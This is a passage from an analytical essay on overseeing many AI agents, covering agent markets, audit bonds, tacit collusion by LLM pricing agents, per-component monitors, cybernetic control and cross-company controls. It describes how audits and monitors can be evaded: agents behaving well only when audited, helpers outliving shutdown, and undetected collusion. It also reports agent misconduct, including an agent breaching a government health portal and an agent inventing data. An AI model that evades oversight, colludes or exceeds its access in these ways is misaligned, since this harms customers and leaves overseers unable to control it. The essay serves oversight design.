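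John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, reports that the societies had only 10 to 17 agents and that people still write the market's rules. It is still unclear whether the market is a better use of computing power than a stronger single model. The researchers plan to test this by comparing the two with the same computing budget.

### Misconduct that pays

*Economy of Minds* is mainly about making agents more capable. It deals with misconduct only in a theoretical appendix, which defines a "malicious" agent as one that bids more than its actions are worth to the market, and proves that such an agent eventually goes bankrupt. An agent that copies customers' data to finish a task faster, and so earns a reward of 12 instead of 10, is not malicious in this sense. It gets richer, and the system makes more agents like it.

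The appendix also covers collusion. Payments within a colluding group cancel out, so the group survives if it earns enough from outside. Qi and colleagues accept that such a cartel may persist or even form a monopoly. They ran no experiments with malicious agents or cartels.

The same selection applies to agents that check others' work. In the scientific research task, verifiers took part in only three of the ten successful episodes that Qi and colleagues list. The executors' prompts had come to include many of the same checks, so a separate verifier added less to the reward. Leaving out the verifier saves work when the only aim is a right answer, but it is risky for oversight because an agent that checks itself may repeat its own mistake. A separate verifier that rarely changes the score won't earn a reward in the market, even if oversight needs it.

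Economists call these externalities, costs that fall on someone outside the transaction. Bids reflect only what the bidders gain or lose. An overseer could charge agents for the harm they do to outsiders, but would first have to detect the harm and put a price on it. The overseer would then again face the problems of collecting information and finding a common measure, at least for harmful actions.

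### A bond in place of a monitor

Penalties can partly replace information even when the overseer sees very few actions. Suppose an agent's operator deposits a bond and loses it if an audit finds misconduct. The overseer audits one action in 200 at random, and the operator can gain $50 from a dishonest action. Misconduct doesn't pay if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

bond × 1/200 > $50

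The bond therefore has to exceed $10,000. The overseer reads only one action in 200 and needs to know only how much the operator could gain from the misconduct, which may be much easier to estimate than the harm it would do.

The saving depends on accurate audits. If audits detect misconduct only half the time, the bond has to exceed $20,000. If they also wrongly find misconduct in 1% of the honest actions they check, an honest operator with a $20,000 bond loses an average of $1 per action, which may be more than the action earns.

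The bond must be even larger if the agent acts faster than audits can be completed. An operator whose agent cheats on every action gets through 200 actions on average before an audit catches one, for a total gain of $10,000. But if the agent acts once a minute and the audit takes a week, it can cheat another 10,080 times before the result arrives. That raises the total gain to $514,000, and a single bond would have to exceed this amount. Pausing the agent until the audit is complete would prevent the extra cheating.

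People could not audit anywhere near one in 200 actions. If the 50 or so cases that people review each week at Anthropic were random audits of the estimated 302 million actions, the bond would have to exceed $302 million to deter a $50 gain. AI monitors could audit far more actions, but their errors would then affect who loses money.

### Whether the fine changes the agent's behaviour

The operator loses the bond, and the agent, as Kolt pointed out, may be indifferent to money. The penalty can still work indirectly, because an operator who keeps losing bonds has a reason to choose another model, restrict what the agent can do, or pay for better monitoring. If the operator only rents the model, the developer may need to bear some of the loss to have a reason to change the training.

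Training could build the penalty into the agent's behaviour. A developer can inspect every action in a test environment, so training needn't depend on catching one in 200. But if the agent can recognise which situations tend to get audited, it may learn to behave well only in those.

Selection works even on agents that care about nothing, so bankruptcy in *Economy of Minds* removes an agent whether or not it wants money. But selection is slow when misconduct is rare. If an agent misbehaves in one action in 100 and audits cover one action in 200, an audit will catch it after 20,000 actions on average, or about two weeks at one action a minute. Removing the agent also achieves little if its replacement runs on the same model and has the same fault.

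Hadfield and Koh doubt more generally that AI agents will behave as economic theory assumes. Some experiments have found that language models make choices consistent with maximising expected benefit, but others have cast doubt on whether the models' preferences are stable. In one 2024 test of strategic reasoning, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. That result is now out of date, as Hadfield and Koh expected.

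Their other reasons don't depend on how capable the models are. Training a model on one task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin. Small departures from the theory may also grow when many agents respond to one another.

Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't tell normal machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model is extreme, but any market that selects agents by success favors those that earn and multiply, so the rules have to make sure that these agents are also useful to people.

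### Names, fences and licences

A bond is useless if an operator can forfeit it and come back under another name. Hadfield and Koh note that agents lack the registration systems that let courts and trading partners identify people and firms. One solution would make a registered person or company liable for everything an agent does, though courts are often reluctant to hold people responsible for actions they couldn't foresee. Another would treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, with its own assets that a court could seize.

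*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed digital credentials for the same purpose. A marketplace could certify that an agent had completed its past transactions, and a buyer could check the signature. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules. Some transactions could also require proof that a unique human is behind the agent, to stop one person from using invented identities to claim many shares of a common resource.

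Their main proposal is to adjust how open agents' markets are to the human economy, which they call permeability. They expect agents' markets to be highly permeable by default, so a crash among trading agents could spread to everyone else. Agents might instead trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Complete separation would be useless, since agents have to buy and sell things that people want. Getting permeability right is also hard because it results from many people's choices and no single company controls it.

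Such a fence would reduce the overseer's work by concentrating it at the points where money crosses. It would do less about harm that involves no payment, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records. The proposal is also untested.

Tomašev and colleagues would use the fenced-off market to settle conflicts between users. If two people's assistants want the same hotel room, one could give it up in return for currency to spend on something its user cares about more. Giving every user the same initial amount would make the bargaining fairer, though a more capable assistant might still get better deals. They expect oversight agents to be crucial and think these agents will need the support of laws and institutions. They don't see markets as a substitute for central oversight.

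Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market for oversight. Governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, which would address Hayek's complaint that a central authority has too little reason to discover anything new. Each government would supervise perhaps a dozen regulators instead of thousands of agents.

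Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. This is Tirole's problem of a supervisor who sides with the supervised, made worse because the supervised party now picks and pays the supervisor. The government can withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, but to do so before a serious accident, it must be able to tell lenient regulators from careful ones. It would need independent tests of the regulators, such as planting faults to see whether they find them.

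### Agents that keep prices high

A market also loses much of its value to an overseer if its agents stop competing, which they can do without exchanging messages. Suppose two sellers each earn $5 a day by charging a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns almost $10 that day, but if the other responds by cutting its price to cost, neither earns anything afterwards. Keeping the price high earns as much in two days, so a seller that cares about next week doesn't undercut.

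According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues studied whether language models would collude without being told to. They found that prices stayed above the competitive level even when they changed the wording of the prompts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) then tested whether such collusion persists when the sellers differ, mainly using agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise long-run profit and gave short-sighted agents a prompt that emphasised immediate profit.

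| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A company that buys work from agents could therefore reduce the risk of collusion by inviting at least five bidders or by limiting what they know about each other's past prices. Using models of different sizes wouldn't help, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The results are also relevant to fines, because they show that agents can respond to an objective that exists only in their prompt. In further tests with GPT-5-mini, agents responded to prompts that told them to avoid collusion, but an operator who profits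 from high prices has little reason to write such a prompt.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where collusion is harder because the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost in this market. Language models sometimes did too, depending on their setup. Agents that chose a new price every round, after seeing the full history of their rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, from a summary of past results, drove prices down towards cost.

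When Bichler and colleagues mixed agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other learned to stay just below it. The first then occasionally cut its price to win some sales. Both prices could stay above cost without settling. An overseer who inspected only the models and prompts would miss this, so Bichler and colleagues conclude that audits must also cover how companies deploy the agents.

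Collusion can take other forms. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models running simulated firms divided up the markets for several products without communicating directly. It also cites work in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI assistants. Each price or recommendation might look reasonable by itself, so a monitor that reads one trajectory at a time could easily miss the pattern.

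Most of these results come from simulations with few sellers. Some evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which adopted pricing algorithms from about 2017. Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

### The case for markets with rules

Defenders of markets can accept much of this criticism, because few of them think prices work without institutions. In a 2026 post on Knowledge Problem about her paper with Brennan McDavid and David Chassin, Lynne Kiesling argues that AI agents move the knowledge problem instead of solving it. The hard part becomes telling an agent what its owner wants, which the owner may not know in advance, as with the can of sparkling water.

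Her example is a local electricity market. Thermostats, batteries and car chargers submit bids based on their owners' preferences, and each device acts on the price that balances supply and demand. The message is as short as the theorems on communication would suggest. The network operator doesn't need to know that one household has to leave at six in the morning and another is away, and can concentrate on keeping the network within its physical limits.

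Kiesling also cites a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which everyone used an AI agent. The agents interfered with each other so much that welfare fell by 88%. They didn't develop prices by themselves, but a price mechanism introduced by the researchers recovered most of the loss. This is good evidence that prices can prevent a kind of harm that arises between agents.

Congestion is a favourable case for markets, though, because a price can make each agent pay for the space it takes from the others. If an agent leaks a customer's address, no price will rise, because the customer isn't bidding for anything. Kiesling proposes treating trust as an engineering requirement, with records that people can audit, ways to override an agent, and clear liability. She argues that constant oversight would defeat the purpose of delegation, but these safeguards still require someone to check the records.

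## Monitors close to the work, and agents that cross company boundaries

A company can also divide up record checking without prices, by giving each monitor one small part of a system to watch.

### One Claude per component

In October 2026, Anthropic's engineers described doing this for the software that stores and combines the company's code (Anthropic, 2026). The company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, or about 21 a minute. The old system couldn't keep up, so the company replaced it within five months with its own, called Scion.

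*Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes the passage on how the team watches the new system. The engineers set up chat channels where each Claude monitors the health of one component, and they call these Claudes "superfans". One watches the cache of frequently used data, and another the queue of changes waiting to be merged. The superfans can read logs and performance figures, and they look for anything strange. The team kept its ordinary alerts but finds them "one-dimensional" by comparison.

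An ordinary alert goes off when a number crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose a cache normally answers 95% of requests and passes the other 5% to slower storage. If it starts answering only 90%, the storage gets twice as many requests. No request has failed, so an alert for failed requests doesn't go off. For another cache, 90% might be normal, but anyone who watched this one every day would notice the change.

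Adding more general alerts doesn't solve this. Congdon, who has worked on such monitoring since 2023, finds most measures that apply to every service hopelessly noisy. If 200 services each have a 1% chance of a false alarm every hour, engineers get 48 false alarms a day and soon stop reading them.

A superfan resembles Hayek's "man on the spot" because it knows what is normal for one component this week. But the man on the spot has facts that head office lacks, while Anthropic has already collected the superfan's information in logs that any other monitor could read. Using one Claude per component mainly helps with computation, because each monitor has less to read and compare. The man on the spot also makes decisions, whereas the team describes the superfans as looking for problems, so an engineer may still have to decide what to do about each problem.

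Superfans watch software rather than the agents that write it, but they can still catch harm that a company-wide monitor would miss. For example, the trajectory of an agent that changed a setting may show only that the tests passed, while the component's own records later show that the change doubled the load on storage.

Congdon built a prototype in which one agent reads a service's code and writes a monitoring plan, ordinary software carries out the plan, and another agent investigates anything unusual before calling a person. It found faults in systems that Congdon didn't understand at all. It also gave clearer signals and cost much less than an agent that watched continuously, so superfans may not be the best design. Neither Anthropic's passage nor Congdon's post gives figures for faults found, false alarms or cost. Anthropic could test superfans by planting the same faults in a dozen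 components and comparing the results with those from ordinary alerts and from a single Claude watching all twelve.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An older theoretical argument for having many specialised monitors comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, living things and organisations. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed that a regulator needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must handle, a principle he called the law of requisite variety.

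Suppose one agent gets stuck in a loop, another deletes a file, and a third leaks a password. Stopping the agent ends the loop, restoring a backup brings back the file, and changing the password closes the leak, but none of these solves the other two problems. An overseer who can only stop agents can fix only the loop, however quickly they act.

The general version assumes that the same response to two different faults never produces the same result. Each response can then lead to a particular result from at most one fault, so R responses can lead to it from at most R faults. With D faults, the overseer is left with at least this many different results:

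D / R

With twelve faults and three responses, there are at least four different results, and the overseer presumably wants only one of them.

The assumption often fails in practice. Cutting off an agent's access to patient records is a single response that prevents thousands of different misuses. Under the law, therefore, only differences that require different responses count, which makes the job easier for an overseer who just has to stop bad actions. But such a broad response also stops useful work. An overseer who wants to avoid that needs more varied responses and has to know when to use each one.

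### Beer's self-regulating units

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, used Ashby's law to design organisations. Managers at the top can't match the variety of everything that happens below them, so most problems have to be solved where they arise. In Beer's Viable System Model, each unit regulates itself and contains a small version of the whole structure. A workshop manages its own work, and so does the factory that contains it. Higher levels set limits, settle conflicts between units and plan ahead.

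This is a middle position in the calculation debate, since it has a centre but doesn't require the centre to know everything. Beer tried it in the early 1970s with Cybersyn, a telex network meant to help Chile's government run state-owned factories. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before the team finished it.

Beer also added an "algedonic" alarm (from the Greek words for pain and pleasure) that bypasses the hierarchy. A direct alarm avoids the control loss that builds up from layer to layer, but nobody filters it. If 1,000 monitors each send one false alarm a month, the person at the top gets about 33 a day. The alarm is therefore useful only if units rarely send it by mistake. Each unit also has to judge how serious its problem is without seeing anyone else's, so the units need a common measure of severity.

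### Applying both ideas to fleets of agents

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies Ashby's and Beer's ideas to companies that run many agents. Each team would oversee its own agents within limits set by the company. Software would handle routine problems, AI systems would investigate unusual ones, and people would make the remaining decisions. The most severe alerts would go straight to the responsible executive.

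The paper turns Ashby's law into a condition for adequate oversight:

human variety × G ≥ agent variety

Here G is the factor by which tools such as automatic sorting and summaries multiply the number of cases people can handle. If people can deal with 50 different cases a week and the agents produce 5,000, G has to be at least 100. If the number of cases grows with the number of pairs of agents, doubling the agents raises the required G to about 400. Telukunta and colleagues call this the "zero-touch deployment paradox", because making agents easier to launch also makes them harder to oversee.

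The warning is sensible, but the condition is hard to use because, as Telukunta and colleagues accept, the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate. G can also be misleading. A filter that discarded 99% of cases at random would reduce 5,000 cases to 50, but it would also discard nearly all the serious ones.

The paper also states the law in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

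H(O) is the variety of the overseer's responses, H(A) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty that remains once the response is known. With the usual definitions, the condition holds for every overseer. For example, an overseer who never responds has an H(O) of zero. The lack of a response gives no information about the agents, so H(A|O) equals H(A) and the right-hand side is also zero. A useful test would have to limit how much uncertainty can remain.

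A simpler condition in the paper concerns failures that spread from agent to agent. If each failure causes k more on average, and k is below 1, one failure leads to this many in total:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, failures can keep spreading. Telukunta and colleagues therefore recommend dividing agents into isolated groups, so that a chain of failures cannot spread beyond its group. This limits the damage even if nobody knows in advance what will go wrong.

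They also carried out three studies of public records. In the first, language models classified 62 incidents, and the lead researcher settled disagreements. Of these incidents, 82% involved more than one of the framework's four levels: single agents, groups of agents, human supervision and the running of the whole fleet. Interactions within groups played a part in 17 of the 62. The researchers had expected many incidents to fall mainly under groups or human supervision, but 84% fell mainly under single agents, partly because the rules assigned each incident to the first level that could have stopped it.

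The second study looked at 22 tools for running agents. None fully monitored how agents affect each other, and only three did so partly. The third scored 35 companies' systems, and all of them fell in the lowest band. The researchers had predicted that human supervision would be the weakest level, but the weakest was again the monitoring of interactions, which none of the companies had publicly documented. They counted missing documentation as a missing safeguard, so the companies may have safeguards that their scores don't reflect.

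These studies show what companies can't easily buy, but they don't test whether Beer's structure or any of the recommended controls reduces harm. Testing that would require comparing similar fleets with and without the controls.

### Agents beyond one company's reach

Beer's units share a top level that can set limits and settle conflicts, but agents from different companies often have no such level. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations agree to shared rules, as in an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

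They describe two ways in which oversight can fail even inside one organisation. Reviewers may have more to check than they can follow, which leads to approval fatigue like that of Claude Code's users. Or each action may be clear, but the reasons for it may be spread across so many agents' records that nobody can reconstruct how the decision came about.

For the first problem, Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slowing the agents or adding reviewers when the workload exceeds it. For the second, they suggest giving reviewers a map of how information flows between agents. A company can check whether this helps by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished jobs and measuring their accuracy and the time they take.

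Agents that start other agents cause a further problem. Suppose an agent starts three helpers, each of these starts three more, and this continues for four rounds. There are now 120 helpers, and they may keep working after someone stops the first agent. Reid and colleagues list three controls:

- Shutdown passed on to sub-agents: every agent that receives an order to stop also stops the helpers it started. If one of the first three helpers fails to do this, the 39 below it keep running.
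- Time limits: each helper stops after, say, an hour, even if no order reaches it.
- Population caps: the platform refuses to start more than, say, 50 helpers at once.

Time limits and population caps need very little information. A time limit stops a forgotten helper even if no overseer knows it exists. But neither control distinguishes useful work from harmful work, so a time limit will also interrupt some helpers that are doing their job.

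Reid and colleagues present these as controls for a single organisation, which can impose them on every agent it runs. If a helper belongs to another company, the organisation can only ask that company to stop it. Each company also logs only what happens within its own boundary and can't inspect the other's agents. Sharing the logs would help only partly, because companies may use the same word differently. An action marked "authorised" might have a manager's approval in one company and only an automatic permission in another.

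Information about harm can also fail to cross the boundary. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Better monitoring inside an AI company may help it discover such a breach sooner, but that doesn't help the victim unless the company also warns them.

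### Identifiers, separate powers and built-in law

Several proposals would give agents from different companies shared infrastructure. To compare them, suppose a hospital's agent orders a bed for a patient's home, and the supplier's agent passes the patient's diagnosis to a courier.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers and activity logs for agents in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier, linking it to a named owner and recording the whole chain of actions. The hospital could then trace the leak to the supplier's agent and know whom to contact, but only after the leak had happened. Reid and colleagues also accept that some harm has no single decisive step. When several reasonable actions combine to cause harm, the record shows who took part but not who was at fault.

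In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) wants to prevent such mistakes by separating powers. Ruan thinks the problem is that the same agent can plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. In the proposed system, one part sets the rules, another does the work, and a third checks the result before anyone receives it or any irreversible action takes place. This check could stop the diagnosis from reaching the courier.

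Human organisations already use this principle when they bar the person who requests a payment from approving it. It is less effective if all three parts run on one model and make the same mistakes. Ruan illustrates the system with a detailed design for settling international payments, not a trial. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation and the design relies on the NetX token, so Ruan has a stake in the proposal.

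*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing systems can confirm that an agent exists and has access, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each agent and tie it to an identified person or company. As the agent worked, software would check its actions against the contracts and laws in force at that moment. Withdrawing the agent's legal authority would act as a kill switch.

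AULA could apply privacy law before the supplier's agent sent the diagnosis. But a courier may need to know that the patient can't walk and that the bed has to go upstairs. Whether sharing this is necessary depends on the house, which no lawmaker has seen. AULA therefore faces Hayek's problem whenever a rule depends on local facts, unless someone on the spot can supply them. Blycha and colleagues list practical testing of the system as an open question, and they recognise that participants who stay outside the system limit it.

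Identifiers seem the best place to start, because companies can adopt them without agreeing on what every agent should do. Separate powers and built-in law could prevent more harm, but they require a checker or a rule that can recognise that harm. None of these proposals would be enough in a case like the Medicare breach. An identifier would give a portal's staff someone to contact, but only if they noticed the intrusion and the agent had presented its identifier.

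### What falls between the monitors

Dividing oversight can leave gaps. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents based on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one, based on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. An agent based on Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

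A monitor watching one of the searching agents might have seen only a sensible search for a file that others had mentioned, while one watching the shared files could have noticed that the file was empty and had no source. Companies that divide up monitoring therefore need to watch what agents share as well as the agents themselves.

There can be similar gaps in responsibility. One company may develop a model, another may build an agent on it, and a third may deploy the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many hands" problem and argues that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve it. Regulators can't easily fill the gap either, because they monitor only intermittently. Licensing competing private overseers would add another party that might assume someone else was checking.

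Separate monitors also duplicate each other's work. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same agent, each runs it 1,000 times a month, and a fault appears once in 10,000 runs. A hospital waits ten months on average for its first case and may dismiss it as bad luck. Together, the hospitals see ten cases a month, but if they don't share what they find, each has to discover the fault for itself.

Some harm can't be detected by any local monitor, however careful. Suppose 100 insurers use agents that normally refuse 5% of claims, and a fault raises this to 6% for people from one district. If each insurer gets 400 claims a month from the district, it can expect 24 refusals instead of 20. The number normally varies by about four from month to month (one standard deviation), so four extra refusals look like chance. Across all the insurers, there are 2,400 refusals instead of 2,000, and the normal variation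 is only about 44, so anyone who adds up the figures can see that something is wrong.

This is the strongest reason to keep some central view, but the centre may need to know little. Each insurer has to report only two numbers a month, its claims and its refusals, and can keep its agents' trajectories to itself. Reid and colleagues cite a similar approach to fraud, a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data.

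The centre could not tell from the insurers' two numbers whether agents gave elderly customers confusing answers, because nobody had asked for a count of complaints. It would still depend on people who deal with customers to suggest what to count.
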